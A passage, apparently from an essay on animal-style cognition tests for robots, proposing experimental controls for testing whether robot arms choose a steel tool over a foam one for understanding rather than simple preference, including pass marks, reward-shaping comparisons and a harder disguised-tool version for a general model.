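The tile matters because an arm that simply preferred steel would pass a test with nails alone. An arm that picked tools at random would get at least 16 of 20 choices right in only about 0.6 per cent of tests, so 16 could be the pass mark for both the standing nail and the tile. The experimenter should set the mark beforehand and swap the tools' positions between trials.

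To find out what shaping contributes, the experimenter could train three groups of several arms each, keeping everything but the reward the same. One group would be rewarded only for success, the second would also get a potential-based term, and the third would instead get ordinary bonuses for reaching and gripping on top of the success reward. If only the arms with ordinary bonuses picked up a tool when the nail was flush, those bonuses would be the likely cause. If all three groups did so, the experimenter should look first for the cause in the training situations.

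A general model would need a harder version of the test, since its training already covers steel and foam. The experimenter could hide a steel head inside a foam cover and paint a foam head to look like steel, so that only the clamp's demonstration showed which tool worked. The experimenter could also let the model practise with one pair of tools and keep its notes, then swap the tools' heads and test it again.

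An arm might still fail because it could not tell the tools apart. After the test, the experimenter could check this as Cook and Fowler did, by rewarding the arm for picking up only one of the tools. If it learned to do so within a few attempts, an inability to tell them apart would not explain its earlier choices.
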